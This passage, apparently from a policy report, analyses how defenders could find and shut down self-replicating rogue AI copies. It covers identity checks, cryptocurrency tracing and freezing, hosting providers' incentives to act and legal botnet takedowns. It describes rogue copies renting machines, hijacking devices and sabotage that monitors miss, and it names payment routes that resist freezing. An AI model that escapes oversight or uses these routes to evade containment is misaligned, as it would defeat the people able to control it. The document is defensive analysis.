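Identity checks meant to stop rogue AIs also apply to everyone else who wants an account. Adler and colleagues accept that anonymity has great value, for example to people who criticise an oppressive government. If every service demanded an identity document, it would be much easier to connect people's names to what they do online, and people without documents could lose access to ordinary services. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that digital identity is vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion, and that these flaws may be insurmountable.

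Iris scans do not require a passport, but they raise other objections. The Conversation pointed out in 2023 that users had to trust the company behind World to delete their biometric data or keep it safe. EPIC, an American privacy group, has criticised companies that pay people for such data, and World has faced legal challenges in several countries.

Adler and colleagues have three replies. The credentials they propose hide a person's identity even if the issuer and the websites collude. Several issuers could offer credentials based on different kinds of proof, including government documents, biometrics and personal connections, so nobody would depend on just one. And if nothing better is available, institutions frightened by AI fraud may impose full identity checks, which would be far worse for privacy.

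The last of these is persuasive, because the pressure for stricter checks will grow whether or not anyone builds a private version. But the first two make defenders' work harder. If nobody can link a person's pseudonyms, a hosting firm that catches a copy can't tell an email provider which of its accounts uses the same credential. Pooling evidence across companies was one of the more promising ways to find copies, and this design deliberately prevents part of it. Several issuers make the system fairer, but one person may be able to collect a credential from each, and rogue agents would use whichever was cheapest.

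Governments could limit the harm by requiring strict checks only for the accounts most useful to a rogue population, especially those used to rent GPUs, and not for email or social media. Most people never rent a GPU and would notice no difference. But a small model needs only one GPU, so the rule would have to cover students, hobbyists and small businesses as well as large customers.

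## Tracing, freezing and seizing money

A copy of a rogue AI that rents its machine has to keep paying for it. Cryptocurrency would be the obvious way to pay, because a program can create a wallet without anyone's permission. But most cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, and much of the money passes through companies that defenders can contact. Defenders could trace payments to find copies, or block them so that the copies lose their machines.

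### The path of one payment

Suppose a copy does some work for a customer who pays in a stablecoin, a token that a company issues and promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. The copy's wallet consists of an address, which anyone can see and pay into, and a private key, a secret number that authorises payments out. To pay the firm that hosts it, the copy uses the key to sign a transfer to a payment processor. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public ledger, check the signature and record the transfer, which is then normally irreversible. The processor pays the hosting firm in ordinary money.

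| Stage | Who can stop the money | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pays the copy | The marketplace or card network, if the payment goes through one | That the seller is a rogue copy |
| The tokens sit in the wallet | The stablecoin's issuer; usually nobody if the money is bitcoin or ether | The wallet's address |
| The copy swaps one currency for another | The exchange, if a company runs it | The address or the customer's account |
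| The copy pays its rent | The payment processor | That the paying address belongs to a copy |
| The hosting firm receives the money | The hosting firm, which can also turn off the machine | Which customer is the copy |

A copy that has paid a week's rent in advance can run for another week after its wallet is frozen, but it can't pay for new copies during that time. In the growth model, the freeze therefore lowers b at once and raises m only after a delay.

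### Linking addresses

An address has no name attached, so investigators look for addresses with the same owner. A bitcoin payment often draws on several addresses, and the payer has to sign for each of them, so investigators assume that one owner controls them all. They can often also recognise the new address that receives the payer's change. On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, they rely more on which wallet first funded another and on which accounts send money to the same place. They learn a name when the money reaches an exchange that has verified its customer's identity.

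The name behind a rogue copy would probably be false or borrowed, but tracing its payments could still be very useful, because few other methods lead from one copy to the rest. A new copy on a rented machine needs some starting money. If parent copies provide this money, the ledger records which copy funded which. Defenders who caught one copy with a decoy could follow its payments to other copies' wallets, and from there to the firms renting them machines.

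Investigators infer these links, though, and mistakes accumulate. If they can correctly follow each transfer 90% of the time, they can follow a chain of ten only 35% of the time. Mixing services, which pool many users' coins and pay them out to new addresses, lower those odds further. And if every copy earned its own money and never paid another copy, there would be no payments between copies to trace.

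### What exchanges must check and report

Exchanges in most large economies must verify their customers, refuse those under sanctions and report suspicious transactions. American companies generally have 30 days to file such a report, so the reports are better suited to building a criminal case than to stopping a fast-growing population.

The "travel rule" requires exchanges to send the payer's and recipient's names with a transfer. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended the rule to cryptocurrency in 2019. By June 2025, 99 jurisdictions had put it into law or were doing so. The task force lets countries exempt transfers under $1,000 from the full requirements, and the American threshold is $3,000. The EU has had no minimum for transfers between companies since December 2024.

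Renting a machine to run a small model costs about $720–1,440 a month, so the American rule would not cover a monthly payment. More importantly, the rule binds companies, so when a copy pays from a wallet it controls, no sending company identifies it and the receiving company has to make its own checks.

The law on mixing services is less settled. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as software on Ethereum. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owns or can change the software, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025, a jury convicted one of the developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering charge. Prosecutors can therefore pursue the people behind a mixer, but the software keeps working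 without them. In the EU, exchanges will be barred from July 2027 from offering anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide transactions.

### Two large thefts

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published figures on what happened to the money. The March figures are from Digital Money Box's *Bybit*, and the last ones are from The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack*, which draws on Bybit's website for rewarding people who helped find the money.

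| Date of count | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |
| Later | – | Over 60% | – |

Within a month of the theft, the hackers had converted 86% of the money into bitcoin and spread it over 9,117 wallets. Investigators could see where most of it was but could do little about it. Between March and April, the frozen share hardly rose, while the share they could no longer trace more than tripled. Tracing is useful only if somebody can freeze or seize the money before investigators lose track of it.

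Defenders did much better in October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Thirty-seven minutes after the main theft, Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze $971 million. Three minutes later, Circle, which issues USDC, froze $823 million. The tracing firm Elliptic later estimated that defenders had frozen 44% of the stolen money, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

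The difference is mainly due to what the hackers stole. Much of the Binance money was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, but nobody can freeze ether or bitcoin in a wallet the thief controls. Two days after the theft, the hackers still had about $2.4 billion in those two currencies. Some smaller networks are exceptions. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a council that used its emergency powers to move some of the stolen assets without the hackers' key.

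Getting money back takes much longer than freezing it. The Justice Department announced on 12 November that it had court approval to seize or keep frozen more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, but Stone (2026), in *Binance Hack Money*, found no date or procedure for returning it. The first major recovery, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026), was $28 million in early December, or 0.4% of the total. This delay would matter less against a rogue AI, since defenders would only need to stop it from spending the money.

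The speed is encouraging, but it may not carry over to rogue AIs. Binance is a huge company that knew what it had lost and which addresses had received it. If a rogue population were paying its rent, there would be no single victim to report the payments.

### What stablecoin issuers can and must do

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain, and its issuer can use the program to blacklist an address, which freezes the tokens there. The issuer can also destroy ("burn") those tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner.

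Tether routinely freezes funds. In April 2026 it said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion across over 2,300 cases, including more than $2.1 billion with American authorities (yyctrader, *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*). *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the Binance case added over $1.5 billion. Circle's own total is less clear because Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026) attributes about 5,700 blacklisted wallets holding $2.5 billion to "Elliptic/Circle".

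These freezes target much larger sums than a rogue copy would hold. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether froze $2.24 billion across 4,858 addresses in a year, or about $461,000 per address. A copy holding a week's rent would have $168–336. Freezing 10,000 such wallets would take about twice as many blacklist entries as Tether made that year and would stop at most $3.4 million. Adding addresses to a blacklist is easy to automate, so investigating each one would be the harder part.

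Mistaken freezes would also be hard to undo. Tether has removed only 3.6% of the addresses it has blacklisted from its list, although many of the rest presumably belong there. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets frozen after the hack did not belong to the hackers. A freeze based on a detector that mostly flags innocent customers would affect far more uninvolved people.

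The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law, takes effect on 18 January 2027. It will require the issuers it covers to be able to seize, freeze or burn their tokens, and to obey any lawful order to do so. The main bank regulator's final rule of October 2026 left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The best guide to that rule is the Treasury's proposal of April 2026. A seizure warrant would count as a lawful order, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) adds that the order would have to identify the tokens or wallet with "reasonable particularity".

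The law firm Sidley notes that issuers would have to freeze transfers between third parties when ordered, but would have no duty to monitor or report them. American officials believe most illicit stablecoin activity takes place through these transfers, according to *Stablecoin Compliance Requirements Under the GENIUS Act* (Wüst, 2026). A copy paying a hosting firm would be making such a transfer. The Act would help defenders who already had a list of addresses, but would not help them compile it.

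### What a court can seize

A court order can compel people and companies to act, but it can't move bitcoin by itself, because the network only accepts transactions signed with the right private key. An exchange holds the keys to the coins its customers keep there, so it can hand them over. A stablecoin issuer can burn the coins and replace them. For bitcoin in a private wallet, the authorities have to get the key, usually by searching the owner's devices and accounts or persuading the owner to cooperate.

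The largest American seizures depended on getting keys. In February 2022, agents with a search warrant found the keys to more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, in a suspect's online storage account. The coins came from a 2016 theft at the exchange Bitfinex. In October 2025 the Justice Department asked a court for ownership of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which it linked to scam compounds in Cambodia. The government already had the coins in its custody but didn't explain how it got the keys. The Binance case went through an issuer instead. In November 2026 the department asked for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC, as Thompson (2026) reported in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*.

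A rogue AI's money would be easier to seize than a criminal's in one respect. A person can memorise a key or hide it on paper, but a copy of the AI that makes its own payments must be able to access its key from the machine it runs on. If a hosting firm preserved that machine's disk and memory instead of wiping them, investigators might recover the key and whatever money it controlled.

American law also allows civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, so it would not matter that an AI can't be a defendant. Prosecutors would still have to connect the money to a crime, which is simple when the coins are stolen but harder when a customer paid the AI for work it actually did.

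### Pressing the banks behind spam

The best evidence on cutting off a whole trade's payments comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything spammers needed to make a sale. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, replica luxury goods and software from the advertised sites. Just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

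The other parts of the business were much easier to replace. Spammers could choose among thousands of hosting firms, rent a thousand hijacked computers for $5 to $200, and register a web address for under a dollar. But getting a new account for accepting card payments took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that banks were the weakest point, but had not tested what would happen if someone put pressure on the banks.

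Brand owners and card networks soon began cutting off sellers' card payments. Investigators bought goods from a site, saw which bank received the money and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that this didn't require a court. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 seller networks over two years and found that a card-payment account nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then recorded what happened to their next purchase from the same network.

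| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Overall, complaints forced sellers to change banks but barely increased the share that could no longer take payments. The effect differed greatly between software sellers and pharmacies. Among software sellers, purchases failed after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints (38%), compared with 18% of accounts without them. Among pharmacies, they failed after 13% of accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. These numbers are small, but messages among the sellers also suggest that the software trade was hit harder. One seller wrote that all the networks selling counterfeit software had closed.

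McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software company pursued every seller and every new account, so banks had no reason to take those sellers as customers. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were richer and better organised. Even so, changing banks was expensive, because a bank could keep the money it had withheld to cover refunds, sometimes more than $1 million.

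Sellers adapted by screening out the investigators. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how fourteen pharmacy networks phoned buyers before accepting some orders, and how payment processors later shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Card networks have also been reluctant to use their power without outside pressure. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that they rarely cut off fraudulent merchants or the banks serving them.

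A rogue population that sold things to the public by card would face the same bottleneck as the spammers, who needed banks because their customers wanted to pay by card. One that kept its savings in stablecoins would depend heavily on two issuers. But a population that earned or stole bitcoin would need neither a bank nor an issuer until it had to pay a supplier that would not accept bitcoin.

### How much money a population can afford to lose

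A copy with a thin profit margin would be very sensitive to lost income. Let e be what it earns a day and r its daily rent. If defenders take a steady share f of its earnings, it can still pay the rent only if

(1 − f)e ≥ r, or f ≤ 1 − r/e

If rent is $48 a day, a copy that earns $58 a day has the $10 surplus assumed earlier and goes broke if it loses more than 17% of its income. A copy that earns $200 a day can lose up to 76% and still pay its rent. If defenders could repeatedly freeze 44% of a population's income, as they did once with the Binance money, they would bankrupt the copies earning $58 a day but only slow the growth of those earning $200.

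A freeze could also do more damage if the copies share their money, because freezing a common fund could stop every copy from growing at once. If each copy has its own wallet, freezing 44% of the wallets eventually ends 44% of the copies and leaves the others unharmed. At a four-day doubling time, the population would make up that loss in a little over three days.

One large theft could change these sums. At the rental prices given earlier, the $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin that the hackers still held after the Binance theft would pay for 10,000 machines for 14 to 27 years. North Korea's hackers have years of practice and the support of a state, and no AI agent has stolen anything close to that amount. If one did, the best chance to stop the money would be in the first hour, before the agent converted it to bitcoin or ether.

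For copies on hijacked machines, r is zero, so they keep running even if f reaches 100%. Freezing all their funds would only stop them from buying things such as accounts, stolen passwords, human help or time on better processors. This could still limit the harm they do. The population on two million television boxes could double its computing power for about $700,000 a year, assuming each H100 costs $2 an hour, but not if all its funds were frozen.

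## Why infrastructure providers do or do not act

Most of the measures so far depend on a company cutting off one of its own customers. The company can often do this within minutes, but it pays for the search and for any mistakes, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Economists call the harm those people would otherwise suffer an externality, because it falls on people outside the transaction.

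### Who pays for a bad customer

Suppose a rogue copy would do harm worth H, and its hosting firm would bear a share x of that harm. Finding the copy costs the firm k, including the cost of cutting off innocent customers by mistake, and losing the copy's business costs it g in profit. If the firm cares only about money, it will look for the copy only if

xH > k + g

The public would want the copy removed whenever H is greater than k + g. In the earlier detection example, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent customers flagged about 11.5 of them for every copy it caught. Checking each of those customers for half an hour at $50 an hour would make k about $290 per copy. If g is $100 and H is $10,000, removal is worthwhile for the public, but the firm has a reason to act only if it bears at least about 4% of the harm.

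That share depends on whom the copy is hurting.

| How the copy gets its computing | Who loses money | The provider's interest in acting |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a machine with a stolen card | The hosting firm, once the cardholder disputes the charge | Strong |
| Takes over a customer's cloud account | The customer, or the firm if it cancels the bill | Fairly strong |
| Pays its own rent | The people it attacks or defrauds | Weak; the firm would lose a paying customer |
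| Pays to use an AI company's API | The people it attacks or defrauds | Mixed; the company earns fees but risks a scandal |
| Hijacks a home device | The owner and the people it attacks | Weak for the internet provider, weaker for the maker, which has already sold the device |

The hardest case for a provider is a rogue AI whose account looks legitimate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that leases machines through its operator's verified billing account and uses them to break into a few hundred organisations. The data centre's records would show a real company that paid its bills. Colgan and colleagues also expect that commercial or legal concerns might make an AI developer unwilling to shut down its own system.

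### How much internet providers differ

Copies on hijacked home devices send their traffic through internet service providers (ISPs), which know the owners' names and can contact or disconnect them. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) is old, but it is the best study of what ISPs do with this power, and it covers much of the world. It used a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had used for real mail. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap received 63 billion messages and connections from 138 million internet addresses. Botnets sent most spam at the time, so each internet address probably belonged to at least one infected machine.

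Ten ISPs accounted for about 30% of these addresses and 50 accounted for more than half, although there were between 4,000 and 100,000 ISPs worldwide. The next 150 in the sample added only 8 percentage points. Most of the 50 were large, established companies that a government could easily reach.

ISPs of similar size often differed a hundredfold in their numbers of infected machines, and more than tenfold within one country. Larger ISPs had slightly fewer infections per customer than small ones, and revenue per customer made no difference. Some of the gap comes from differences between customers, and some from a flaw in the data, because an ISP that blocks outgoing spam appears to have fewer infected machines than it does. But a hundredfold gap is hard to explain unless managers have a lot of freedom to decide how much effort to put into reducing infections.

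Many ISPs were not trying very hard. One with over four million customers told researchers that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If only 1% of its customers had infected machines, it would have needed more than three years to contact each of them once. If 5% did, as security researchers usually estimated, it would have needed almost 17 years.

The concentration makes suppression easier, since defenders could reach half of a similar population by persuading 50 companies. It helps less with eradication, because if those 50 cleaned all their machines and the others did nothing, a population that doubled every four days could make up the loss in four days, as long as it could still find new machines.

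### What happens to complaints

A hosting firm usually learns about a bad customer from an abuse report, a message from a victim or a security group asking it to act. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Çetin and colleagues, 2017) reports that an average-sized provider can easily receive thousands of these a day. Whether to act on them is mostly up to the provider.

Ordinary hosts do respond to abuse reports, but not quickly. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch (2018) sent 38,924 reports about web addresses that were distributing malware, and found that the malware stayed online for an average of 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes. If a rogue AI population doubles every four days, defenders have to remove the average copy within 5.8 days to stop it growing. Hosts responding at the same speed would leave 2.7 days for somebody to notice and report each copy. This is optimistic,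 because a host can confirm a malware report by opening a link, while an outsider who suspects that a copy is running quietly on a rented machine has no link to send.

*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment with 480 reports about hacked websites. Detailed reports significantly increased the share of sites that were cleaned, compared with a group of hacked sites that nobody reported. Whether the sender was an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation made no detectable difference. Hosts that opened a page of clean-up advice were much more likely to fix the problem, though perhaps because they were more diligent to begin with.

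The owners of those websites were victims, so cleaning up was in everybody's interest. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) studies a hosting company with much less reason to help. The company had a reputation for tolerating abuse, and Dutch investigators who had raided it gave the researchers access to nine years of its internal records. Only 2.6% of 1.3 million abuse reports led the company even to notify the customer responsible.

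| Subject of the report | Reports | Share that led to a notice | Median time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |
| Port scanning (probing other people's machines for openings) and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Botnet control servers and floods of traffic | 9,480 | 11% | 28 hours |
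| Spam | 40,118 | 19% | 34 hours |
| Child abuse images and other harmful content | 9,247 | 46% | Under an hour |

A copy of a rogue AI that broke into other machines would mostly generate reports of scanning and password guessing, which the company usually ignored. Even customers who received a notice seldom lost their accounts. One reseller kept its service throughout, despite more than 18,000 reports about malware and similar attacks. The researchers found only four customers whom the company had dropped for abuse. All four had flooded other networks with traffic, which also slowed the company's own network.

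The company paid much more attention to Spamhaus, a non-profit that publishes lists of addresses involved in abuse. Many email services refuse mail from listed addresses. If a host ignores a listing, Spamhaus can extend it to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the host's entire network. In 2011 the company told a customer that it hadn't cared about the first listings, but that Spamhaus had now listed all the company's addresses and thousands of people couldn't send email. Over the nine years, Spamhaus's reports led to notices in 60% of spam cases and 84% of cases involving botnet control servers.

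This seems to contradict the experiment, in which the sender's identity didn't matter. The results probably differ because none of the experiment's three senders could punish a host, whereas Spamhaus could. Spamhaus may also have sent better evidence, and Bijmans and colleagues avoid generalising from one company. But their records fit the inequality above very well, since the company acted mainly when ignoring a report would have harmed it.

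### Hosts that ignore complaints on purpose

Some hosting providers sell their willingness to ignore abuse complaints. Criminals call them "bulletproof" hosts. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, describes one called Virtualine, which advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted about how much abuse it had ignored. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that it received almost a fifth of the illicit funds that researchers tracked this year. In October the FBI seized its web address, which closed the site where it sold its services but did not by itself turn off its customers' machines.

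For a host like this, g is the whole business and x is close to zero, so governments have tried to raise x through sanctions. American sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, which gives its suppliers a reason to drop it. The Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Zservers in early 2025 and another, Aeza Group, about five months later, according to The Hacker News (2025).

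Aeza's response to the sanctions, which took effect on 1 July 2025, is the best documented. On 10 July the company Hypercore obtained a new network number, the identifier that other networks use to route traffic, and by 20 July blocks of Aeza's internet addresses were moving to it. Silent Push, the security firm that spotted the move, counted more than 2,100 addresses already there. Because the addresses moved with their users, some customers may not have had to do anything.

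The United States named Hypercore as an Aeza front on 19 November, four months after the move, as AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports. The same day, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host. The security firm Intel 471 had known the real name of Media Land's director since 2017, as its *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) notes.

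The pressure continued in 2026. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned First VPN Service in July, two months after European police took down its equipment. The service had helped ransomware gangs hide their origins. American prosecutors also charged three Russians and the hosting services they ran over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*.

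Intel 471 concludes that this has changed who supplies the market without reducing demand. Several long-dominant hosts have fallen, and a larger number of newcomers have replaced them. For anyone hunting rogue copies, that could be worse than a few big hosts with well-known addresses.

Still, bulletproof hosts might suit a rogue population less well than they suit criminals. Most of the uses Intel 471 lists, such as phishing pages and control servers for malware, need little computing power, so these hosts may have few GPUs to rent out. They would better suit small programs that call a model through an API, but the AI company could still cut off those programs' access to the model.

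### Changing the calculation

The evidence is strongest for shared blocklists. They raise x without a court or a new law, and they worked on a company that ignored almost everyone else. A similar list could name hosts that repeatedly kept rogue copies online, and other networks could refuse their traffic. However, this pressure works by hurting the host's innocent customers. Blocklists would also do little about copies that pay for their hosting and attack nobody, because nobody would have grounds to list them.

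Legal liability gives providers a more direct reason to act. Van Eeten and colleagues describe a 2008 proposal to make ISPs liable for their customers' infected machines and charge them fixed damages if they were slow to respond. Legal scholars doubted that liability would work, because victims would struggle to prove their case. But a credible legal threat can work. The Dutch host ignored almost all copyright complaints but gave customers only 12 to 24 hours to deal with those from lawyers or BREIN, the Dutch copyright watchdog. In a case involving football's Premier League, it first offered to move a customer's pirate streams to a more "offshore" address, but reconsidered after the league took legal action.

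Too much liability can make companies cut off the wrong people. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence its critics* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her in 2025. The companies needed no persuading, because serving her could have brought them penalties and dropping her lost them almost no business.

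A safe harbour is a legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for good-faith cut-offs would stop customers from suing a host that closed their accounts by mistake. This lowers k, but if x is zero the host still has no reason to look. It would probably work better with a duty attached, as in American copyright law, which protects hosts that remove material after a complaint. Bijmans and colleagues note that an industry group's guidelines give copyright complaints a higher priority in North America for this reason. The guidelines are weaker evidence of what hosts actually do than of what they are advised to do.

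A duty to report rogue agents would mainly help other companies find copies of their own. It wouldn't by itself make the reporting company remove anything, but the channel for reports can affect how a host responds. Under government pressure, the Dutch host opened a website for takedown requests, and 94% of the child-abuse reports filed there led to a swift notice. Bijmans and colleagues would also like one set of trusted reporters for malware across Europe or the world, instead of the separate national appointments under EU law.

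Public rankings could shame respectable companies into acting, if the rankings were fair. Lists of the worst ISPs usually show the biggest ones, so many people in the industry wrongly believed that big ISPs were worse than small ones. Ranking ISPs by infected machines per customer would fix this. But rankings do little to a host whose customers don't mind its reputation. The Dutch company appeared on lists of the worst hosts from the early 2010s, changed its name several times and was still in business in 2025.

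Insurance is the most speculative remedy. An insurer could charge careless hosts higher premiums, but only to cover losses that the hosts would otherwise have to pay. Without liability, hosts would not have to pay for harm to outsiders and insurers would not cover it, so insurance would add to the effect of liability but could not replace it.

### What companies have committed to

AI companies have more to lose than cloud firms if one of their models goes rogue, because everyone would know whose model it was. They therefore have a strong reason to stop it, but a weaker one to tell anybody, as the Medicare case suggests. The incentive largely disappears if the copies run on another company's open-weight model. A cloud firm would rarely be named in either case, and the makers of the unbranded television boxes in Anthropic's tests have little reputation to protect.

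Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face break-in. When its monitoring raises a serious alert, staff must now pause the agents unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by about 12:33, five hours before staff actually began stopping the runs. The rule is useful because it makes pausing the default, so nobody has to persuade colleagues first. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

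Anthropic has focused on detecting sabotage by its own models. Across ten trials, its monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks every time and caught only eight every time. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a "kill switch" that lets a business block its agents' credentials, up to those of an entire company account.

These measures all apply to agents that a company runs itself or manages for a customer. Axios mentions no cloud firm or device maker that has promised to search for rogue copies among its customers, or to remove a copy within a fixed time after it is reported.

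## Legal authority for takedowns

If a provider refuses to act, or the copies are on home computers that no provider controls, defenders need the legal power to act themselves. Police and technology companies have used such powers against botnets for more than 15 years, in coordinated operations called takedowns. The results of these operations are the best available guide to what a takedown of rogue AI copies might achieve, although most botnets relied on a central server and rogue copies may not need one.

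### How a takedown works

The malware on a botnet's machines regularly contacts a command server for orders or updates. It usually finds the server by looking up a domain name, such as example.com. Defenders can interrupt this process at several points.

| Step | Effect on the infected machines | Usual legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers | The malware stays but receives no orders | A warrant in the country where the server is |
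| Seizing domains | The malware can't find its command server | A court order to the registry that manages the names |
| Redirecting traffic ("sinkholing") | The malware contacts a server that defenders control, so they can count the machines | Control of the domains, or an order to internet providers |
| Sending a delete command | The malware removes itself | A warrant to enter and alter the machines |

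Only the delete command removes the malware. After the other steps, it remains and may start working again if its operators find another way to reach it.

### Warrants and lawsuits in the United States

Federal judges in the United States can normally authorise searches only in their own district, one of 94. A December 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure made an exception for remote searches. One judge can now let investigators search computers remotely in any number of districts if technical means conceal where the computers are, or if the case concerns hacking that has damaged computers in five or more districts. Investigators have up to 14 days to use a warrant and must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, though a judge can let them delay the notice. Critics such as Senator Ron Wyden objected that one warrant could cover thousands of victims'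 computers.

The amendment covers searching computers and seizing or copying information. It does not mention deleting anything, but judges have approved deletions. A warrant can cover a computer even if its owner isn't suspected of a crime.

Companies can also go to court themselves. Microsoft pioneered this in 2010, when it sued the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet and a court ordered 277 domains shut off. In 2025, Google sued 25 unnamed defendants under hacking and racketeering laws over BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million infected devices. Google made its first request to the court in secret so that the defendants could not prepare.

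The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) gave domain registries three business days to start transferring a botnet's domains to Google, or five if the company that had registered a domain did not help. Hosting firms had a weaker obligation, as Google could serve the order on them and request their "best efforts" to block traffic and disable servers. If the operators moved to new domains, Google could ask the court to add them to the order. The order did not authorise anyone to clean the infected devices.

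Schneier (2025), in *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators*, described Google's lawsuit as a private company stepping into a void that governments had left. A company that asks a court for too much can harm people who are not part of the case. In 2014 a judge let Microsoft take over domains belonging to No-IP, a service that both criminals and ordinary customers used, and many legitimate sites went offline.

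### Powers in France, Germany and the Netherlands

French investigators can enter computers remotely in organised-crime cases if a judge agrees. In 2019, in one of the largest remote clean-ups, French gendarmes took over the command server of the Retadup worm, and the worm then deleted itself from about 850,000 machines.

Since 2019, Dutch law has let police break into a device that a suspect is using and make data on it inaccessible, if an investigating judge gives permission. Dutch prosecutors direct these operations. The national prosecution service had authority over this November's operation against the Gootloader malware, in which police took down 14 servers, according to the Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

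A German bill that went before the Bundestag in 2026 would grant broader powers. It would let the federal police forces forbid the operation of computer systems, redirect or block traffic, and read, delete or change dangerous data. It would also make digital service providers pass on official warnings to affected customers, as telecoms companies already must. The bill covers cyberattacks in general, but it may suit rogue AI better than the American and Dutch rules because its purpose is to avert danger, whether or not there is a suspect.

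### What four operations achieved

| Target | Machines cleaned | Preparation | Countries taking part | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | Up to about 1.6 million | Two years | Eight, with help from others | Yes, within seven months |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 in the United States, and others abroad | 11 months from finding the server to the first US warrant | France led; the US and others took part | Other versions stayed in use |
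| Operation Endgame, 2024 onwards | Nearly 16,000 websites in 2026 | About two years before the first action | Nine in the latest phase | Several targets did |
| BadBox 2.0, 2024–25 | None under Google's court order; over 500,000 cut off | Not published | Mainly Germany and the US, acting separately | Yes, by November 2026 |

**Emotet** spread through spam, and its operators sold access to the computers it infected. The takedown took two years to plan, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred servers, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together.

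The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains how police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own, which infected machines downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the machines off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. On 25 April, German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet itself, as HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) describes.

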